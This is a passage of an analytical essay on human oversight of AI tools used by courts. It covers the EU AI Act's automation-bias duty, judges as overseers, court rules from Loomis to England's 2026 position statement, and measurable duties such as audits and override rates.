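The Act divides responsibility between the provider, usually the company that develops a system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable overseers "to remain aware" of their possible tendency to rely too much on the system, which the article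 calls automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act's rule on automation bias is the first in EU law to name a cognitive bias. The Act names no other bias, although overseers probably have several.

European courts do not have to comply with any of this yet. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on this list, because technical standards and national regulators were behind schedule. Systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A court that installs a tool in November 2027 could therefore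 use it for more than two and a half years before the oversight duties apply. The regulation also softened a separate duty on training. Organisations originally had to ensure that their staff understood AI, and now have to take measures that support this.

### Why awareness is hard to enforce

Laux and Ruschemeier first object that the Act puts the duty in the wrong place, since only the provider's article mentions automation bias. A provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the court controls caseloads, training and working conditions, which also cause the bias. The company behind the Los Angeles assistant, for instance, could not give an attorney a fifth minute per file. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 26 should be read as covering automation bias too, so that deployers, such as courts, are responsible for the causes they control. This reading is only plausible, because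 the article's text does not mention the bias.

Providers may also read the duty as requiring only a notice in the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier reject this interpretation because Article 14 requires effective oversight, and nobody can call a notice effective without testing it. The experiments strongly support their view. Urging people to be attentive did not make them more vigilant, and the Pakistani doctors who followed errors planted in ChatGPT's output had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically.

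It is also hard to prove whether a judge was aware of the risk of trusting an AI score too much. Courts do establish other states of mind, such as a burglar's intent, but trusting a score too much usually leaves weaker evidence. One wrong decision rarely shows bias, because a careful person might have made the same mistake.

By a rough calculation, an investigator might need to check hundreds of decisions to detect that a reviewer relies too much on software. Suppose that careful reviewers get a certain question wrong 20 per cent of the time without software, and that this reviewer accepts 40 per cent of the software's wrong answers. The investigator needs about 36 cases in which the software was wrong to have an 80 per cent chance of telling her apart from a careful colleague by the usual statistical standard. If the software is wrong 5 per cent of the time, that means working out the right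 answer in about 720 of her decisions.

Experiments that re-create the conditions of a decision would be slow and expensive. Psychologists might one day develop a standard test for automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier note that researchers still dispute how well an existing psychological test, the Implicit Association Test for unconscious prejudice, predicts behaviour. For now, they expect cases to depend on expert witnesses, who would examine the working conditions, the information that overseers received and the time stamps on their decisions.

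Even an expert needs some idea of what the unbiased decision would have been to recognize a biased one. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that legal proceedings offer no such standard, because the outcome of one legal procedure can only be assessed through another. That is true of criminal sentences but too strong for much of what court software does. A debt claim either arrived before the deadline or did not, and anyone with a law library can check whether a precedent exists. The duty is therefore easier to enforce for clerical facts and citations than for the judgments that matter most to a defendant.

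The Act also addresses the risk that people accept too much advice but not the risk that they reject too much, which could encourage providers to design systems that people readily override. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have chosen this deliberately because they preferred human mistakes to transferring power to machines. When Kentucky's judges rejected the tool's recommendation, they usually required money bail from someone the tool would have released. A law that treats overrides as the safer error may therefore keep people in jail.

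Another European rule depends on how much the machine's output influenced the result, rather than on the overseer's awareness. EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a score can be such a decision if a lender's final answer depends decisively on it, even when an employee can decide otherwise. By this test, an organisation could satisfy both oversight articles of the AI Act and still be making automated decisions. Influence is a better criterion than awareness, the focus of Article 14, but Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that outsiders can prove that a person really made the decision.

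They propose that the Act's technical standards refer to current research on automation bias. Testing each oversight arrangement with real users would provide the best evidence, though they doubt that regulators will require such expensive testing for every system. A checklist approved by psychologists would be cheaper, but it would become outdated unless revised, because much of the relevant evidence dates from the past two years.

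### Are judges the right overseers?

A court could simply designate its judges as the competent people Article 26 requires. Banks (2026), in *Judges-in-the-loop?*, assesses this arrangement by examining judges' professional responsibilities, skills, motivations and biases. Banks concludes that overseeing a high-risk system is too big a task for the judges who use it to handle alone, and proposes a different way of involving them.

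Judges are trained to test a witness's story and find flaws in an argument. This prepares them well to reject a score that ignores a stay in hospital, but poorly to notice that a tool overestimates risk for one group of defendants. Judges see one case at a time, so, like the doctors who used Epic's sepsis model, they cannot tell how often the tool is wrong overall.

A judge's motives can also conflict with her duty as an overseer. If she fears being blamed for releasing someone, she has a reason to look hard for errors in advice to release and to accept advice to detain. An official who only audited the software would not face that pressure.

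Judicial independence protects a judge from a ministry that wants her to follow its tool, which is one reason to prefer her to an ordinary civil servant as the tool's overseer. But it also means no manager can order her to open the defendant's criminal record or spend ten minutes on a file. The AI Act forbids regulators to interfere with judges acting in their judicial capacity, so an inspector may be able to examine the tool in detail but not how a judge used it in a case.

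*From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight* (2026) argues that responsibility should not rest only with judges, who may lack full control over the systems, and proposes dedicated oversight bodies for judicial AI. Such a body could count errors across thousands of cases, but it could not inform a judge of a particular person's circumstances, such as a stay in hospital. It would therefore supplement judges' review of individual cases rather than replace it.

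### Warnings, verification and bans

Courts have set their own rules without waiting for the AI Act, and their approaches vary. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court relied mainly on warnings. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two lesser charges after a drive-by shooting, and the judge referred to his high COMPAS scores at sentencing. Loomis argued that he could not properly challenge the scores because the company kept its method secret.

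The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but set conditions for future use of COMPAS scores. Any report that gives a judge the scores must warn that the company does not disclose how it weighs the factors, that the scores describe groups and cannot identify a particular high-risk person, and that some studies have raised the question of whether the tool rates minority offenders' risk too high. It must also say that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population and that its makers did not develop it for sentencing. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

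These are useful things for a judge to know, but none of them prompts her to compare the answers behind the score with the file. The court pointed out that Loomis himself could check the answers, which leaves the checking to the defence. A warning that appears in every report is also likely to be ignored, as hospital alerts often are. The condition about independent reasons is easy to meet, since in almost any serious case a judge can find other grounds for the sentence she has in mind.

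The US federal judiciary's interim guidance of July 2025 focuses on verification. It lets courts use and experiment with AI but recommends that users independently verify everything it produces. It also cautions courts against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases. People who use AI, or approve its use, remain accountable for the work. The guidance encourages each court to write its own policy, but when Jaitley and colleagues surveyed federal judges five months later, nearly a quarter still had no official policy in their chambers.

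England and Wales have gone further. In its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, published on 9 October 2026, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary promises that AI will "support but not replace judicial decision-making". Rose's *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (2026) reports that every output a judge uses must be "reviewed, verified and approved by the responsible judicial office holder". According to another account, Scottish Legal News' *England*, AI may not determine outcomes or displace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion.

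The statement supplements the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which also covers clerks, judicial assistants, legal advisers and other support staff. Including staff matters because an intern and a law clerk used AI for the two American orders that judges withdrew. But when the guidance came out, Lord Justice Birss, the lead judge for AI, stressed judges' personal responsibility for "all material produced in their name", as UK Human Rights Blog's *The latest judicial guidance on AI* (2025) reports.

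Taken literally, the English rule would defeat much of the tools' purpose, because fully verifying a summary means reading the documents. The judiciary's pilots tested how much human checking different outputs need, so it evidently knows that a transcript and a chronology differ in this respect, yet the rule covers every output. Judges with heavy caseloads will probably decide for themselves what "verified" means. One may compare every date with the file, while another may read the summary twice and find it sensible.

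The more promising part of the English scheme is its vetting of tools, which does not depend on the judge's attention. Judges may use only approved tools, and a central steering group assesses the legal, ethical, operational and security issues before any new product or use goes ahead. Staff can also raise concerns with the group. It could stop a bad tool from reaching several thousand judges, who would otherwise each have to find its faults alone.

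Some courts prefer to keep generative AI out of judging altogether. In 2024, the Supreme Court of New South Wales, in Australia, issued guidelines telling its judges not to use it to formulate reasons or analyse evidence for a judgment, or even to proofread a draft. Rules in Quebec also bar generative AI from deciding cases.

| Rule | What AI may do | What the judge must do | What would reveal a breach |
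|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin, *Loomis* | Supply a risk score for sentencing | Give other reasons that support the sentence | A sentence without such reasons |
| US federal courts | Help with work other than core judicial functions | Verify all output independently | A false statement in an order |
| England and Wales | Support judges through approved tools | Review, verify and approve every output | A false statement, or an unapproved tool |
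| New South Wales | No part in reasons or the analysis of evidence | Keep drafts out of the software | Proof that she used it |

A judge could break the verification rules for years without anyone finding out, as long as the tool was right. A ban on using AI is clearer, and a judge who obeys it has no AI draft to check. But it works only if people obey it, and the intern in New Jersey did not. It also gives up the benefits of tools whose answers are quick to check. A ban only on letting AI decide cases does not cover a judge who signs an AI draft after a glance, because she has legally decided the case.

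### Does the duty to oversee protect bad tools?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks that rules like these can do more harm than good. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty-three were laws or proposed laws, eight gave official guidance, and ten concerned controversial risk tools, either those used in criminal courts or the one used by Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline. The mildest policies restrict only fully automated decisions. Others emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and the strictest require human involvement to be meaningful.

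Green argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them, and so the policies make faulty tools look acceptable. An agency that would otherwise struggle to defend an unreliable algorithm can point out that a person makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, the vendor and the agency can blame that person, who chose neither the tool nor the caseload.

On the first step, Green wrote that the "vast majority" of research shows people failing at oversight. This now looks too sweeping for courts. People can oversee software tolerably well when they have their own source of information, like the Wisconsin judge and the hotline workers, or can check its answers quickly, like the Los Angeles law students. But Green's criticism still applies to policies that assume oversight will work without testing it. A legislature that requires human review of every algorithm does not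 know whether the reviewers will have either advantage.

There is also evidence that oversight makes tools look acceptable. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes strong evidence that people are more willing to adopt an AI system when a human is involved, but only limited evidence that the human reduces its risks. This reassurance is sometimes justified, since some overseers do catch errors. But if the public is equally reassured whether or not the oversight works, an agency has little incentive to find out whether it does. Verfassungsblog (2025) similarly warns that the human safeguards in EU technology law may provide only the appearance of oversight.

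The claim about blame needs some adjustment for judges, because Green worries most about low-level staff who are blamed in place of their superiors. A judge is a powerful official, and in the United States people generally cannot sue her for damages over a judicial decision. The vendor says the judge decided, and the court says it followed its procedure, so the blame can fall on a judge who does not have to pay. In San Francisco, the apparent mistake was in a form that someone else had filled in, but only the judge formally decided to release the man.

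Holding judges responsible still has some use. A judge who knows she will answer for an invented quotation has a reason to look it up, and both American judges tightened their procedures after embarrassing letters from a senator. Responsibility works best when the judge can find the error with reasonable effort. It is unfair, and probably ineffective, when the error lies in weights the company keeps secret.

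#### Approval before use

Green proposes making institutions, rather than individual overseers, the main safeguard. Before adopting an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm is suitable, and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The agency would then publish this justification, and could use the algorithm only after public review and democratic approval.

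The AI Act partly secures real oversight by judges. Public bodies must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they deploy a high-risk system (Council of the European Union, 2024). But the court makes that assessment itself, and the Act doesn't require the public to approve it. England's steering group also reviews tools in advance, although its members answer to the judiciary rather than voters.

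After years of objections, Pennsylvania ended up with a sentencing tool that most of the judges Pruss interviewed ignored. Green could fairly answer that an ignored tool does little damage, and that requiring evidence would have stopped this one sooner. Still, the case is a warning that public review focused on winning approval may produce a tool that isn't useful.

A strict demand for evidence would also be circular, because a court can learn how its judges respond to a tool only by letting some of them use it. A court could instead approve a trial first and make wider use depend on the results. Dane County ran roughly this kind of trial when it gave the judge a score in every second case. Few courts would want to publish a result that showed no benefit, which is a good reason to make them commit to publication in advance.

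### What a human judge is for

Green does not want machines to make these decisions. In this argument, oversight means a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a result. There are also reasons to keep a human judge that have little to do with catching the algorithm's errors.

Discretion lets a judge respond to facts nobody planned for, such as the hospital stay in the bail example. Green acknowledges that it also allows bias and arbitrariness, and that there is no objectively correct balance between treating everyone alike and treating each person as an individual.

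A judge also owes the losing side reasons. If she writes that she refused bail because the defendant had threatened a witness, his lawyer can dispute the threat. A risk score of 5 gives the lawyer much less to dispute, although an open checklist like the PSA at least lists the facts used to calculate it. Reasons make an appeal possible and give the public something to criticise when it decides whether a judge should keep her job.

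These advantages remain even if judges are mediocre at spotting software errors, as long as they still do the reasoning. Poor oversight is therefore not in itself a reason to automate the decision. If a judge signs an order without thinking, it may contain excellent reasons that nobody held, and an appeal against it disputes an argument that no judge made. McNall, the British tax judge who used AI only to summarise the papers, says he did the reasoning himself.

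It would help to separate judging from checking for errors. The judge decides, gives reasons and answers for them. Finding errors in a form or a draft is skilled clerical work that a second reader, an auditor or ordinary software can often do better, and the law need not assign it to the judge merely because she is the most senior person involved.

### Why appeals seldom reveal inattention

Appeal courts are unlikely to catch judges who do not check, because they review the order and the reasons, which look the same whether the judge spent an hour on the file or just accepted a draft. The judge's screen history is not normally part of the record, and courts protect the privacy of judges' deliberations for good reasons.

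The usual standards of review make this harder. On questions of discretion, such as bail or sentence length, an appeal court normally asks whether the decision was within a reasonable range, and a careless decision often is. Even when the court finds an error, it may uphold a result that would have been the same anyway, as happened with the school order in Johannesburg. That is sensible for the parties, who need an answer about the children's school, but it means the judge's inattention has no effect on the outcome.

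*Loomis* shows how little evidence an appeal court has about whether a score influenced a sentence. The sentencing judge said afterwards that the score had merely supported a conclusion he had reached on other grounds, and that he would have imposed the same sentence without it. The Supreme Court accepted this. The judge may well have been right, but the psychologists' experiments suggest that people are poor at identifying what influenced them, and the court could not compare his sentence with one he had reached without seeing the score.

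Most errors never get that far. The share that appeals correct is roughly

share corrected = n × a × r

where n is the chance that the losing side notices the error, a is the chance that it then appeals, and r is the chance that the appeal court reverses the decision because of it. With invented values of 30, 20 and 50 per cent, appeals would correct 3 per cent of errors. In a default judgment, where the defendant has usually never appeared, n is close to zero. Bail brings a different problem, because a defendant may be free, or convicted, before an appeal court hears the case.

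A stricter rule about process could raise r. India's Supreme Court adopted such a rule when it held that a ruling based on invented precedents does not count as a ruling, whatever its result. This gives judges a strong reason to look up their citations, but it would not address a summary that omitted the best argument, because the appeal court would find no false statement to object to.

### Duties that someone can measure

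If neither awareness nor appeals are enough, a rule can require actions that leave evidence. People who want to look diligent will find the weakness in each of these requirements.

| Duty | What it can show | What it misses | How to comply without checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep logs | Which pages someone opened, and for how long | Whether she took them in | Open the page and do something else |
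| Audit random files | How many errors survived review | Questions without a correct answer | Take care only with files likely to be audited |
| Plant test cases | The share of known errors that reviewers catch | Errors unlike the planted ones | Learn to recognise the tests |
| Publish override rates | How often people depart from the advice | Whether they were right to | Override a few unimportant cases |
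| Record reasons | Which facts prompted a decision | Reasons that someone invented afterwards | Reuse a stock phrase |

The AI Act already requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and deployers must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months. That is short for a court, since a case can take longer to reach an appeal. The logs are most useful in extreme cases. For example, an attorney who approved a 55-page file nine seconds after opening it did not read it, though she may have checked two highlighted passages and been right to stop there. If a court disciplined everyone who fell below some minimum time, staff would soon leave files open without reading them.

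Published override rates are the easiest of these measures to produce but also the easiest to misread, because they do not separate corrections from new errors. For example, two reviewers might each check 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and each change 68, an override rate of 6.8 per cent. If the first corrects 30 wrong outputs and overturns 38 right ones, 58 errors result, whereas if the second corrects 10 and overturns 58, 98 result. A court would have to audit the files to see this difference. In bail decisions, even an audit would not show all of it, because of the selective labels problem.

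Publishing override rates might also change judges' behaviour for the worse. A judge who stands for election may not want to be known for overriding recommendations to detain. A court could publish a combined rate for all its judges and show each judge their own rate in private. This would reduce public accountability somewhat but make decisions more honest, which seems worthwhile while nobody can say what a good override rate would be.

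Rules that require reasons only for departing from the advice make agreeing less work, but this flaw is easier to fix. Judges in Kentucky and call workers in Allegheny County both faced an extra step only when they departed from the advice. A court could instead ask judges to explain their decision in one sentence in a random tenth of all cases, whether or not they followed the advice. Agreeing would no longer be the effortless choice, and the total paperwork would stay small.

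Random audits are the most direct way to measure how many errors got through. If about 4 per cent of approved filings contain a serious defect, a court needs to audit roughly 370 randomly chosen files to estimate that rate to within two percentage points, whereas San Francisco's sheriff reviewed 22. In a court like Los Angeles's, which receives up to 30,000 requests a year, 370 files would be a little over 1 per cent of the total, although each audit would take far longer than the four minutes spent on the original review.

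Someone outside the judge's chambers has to run these audits without giving a government a way to pressure judges. An oversight body within the judiciary could do this if it examined documents rather than the merits of decisions, and published error rates for each tool and court without naming the judge. If an audit found that reviewers were missing too many defects, the court would have to change the tool, the caseload or the review, rather than just remind everyone that they remain fully accountable.
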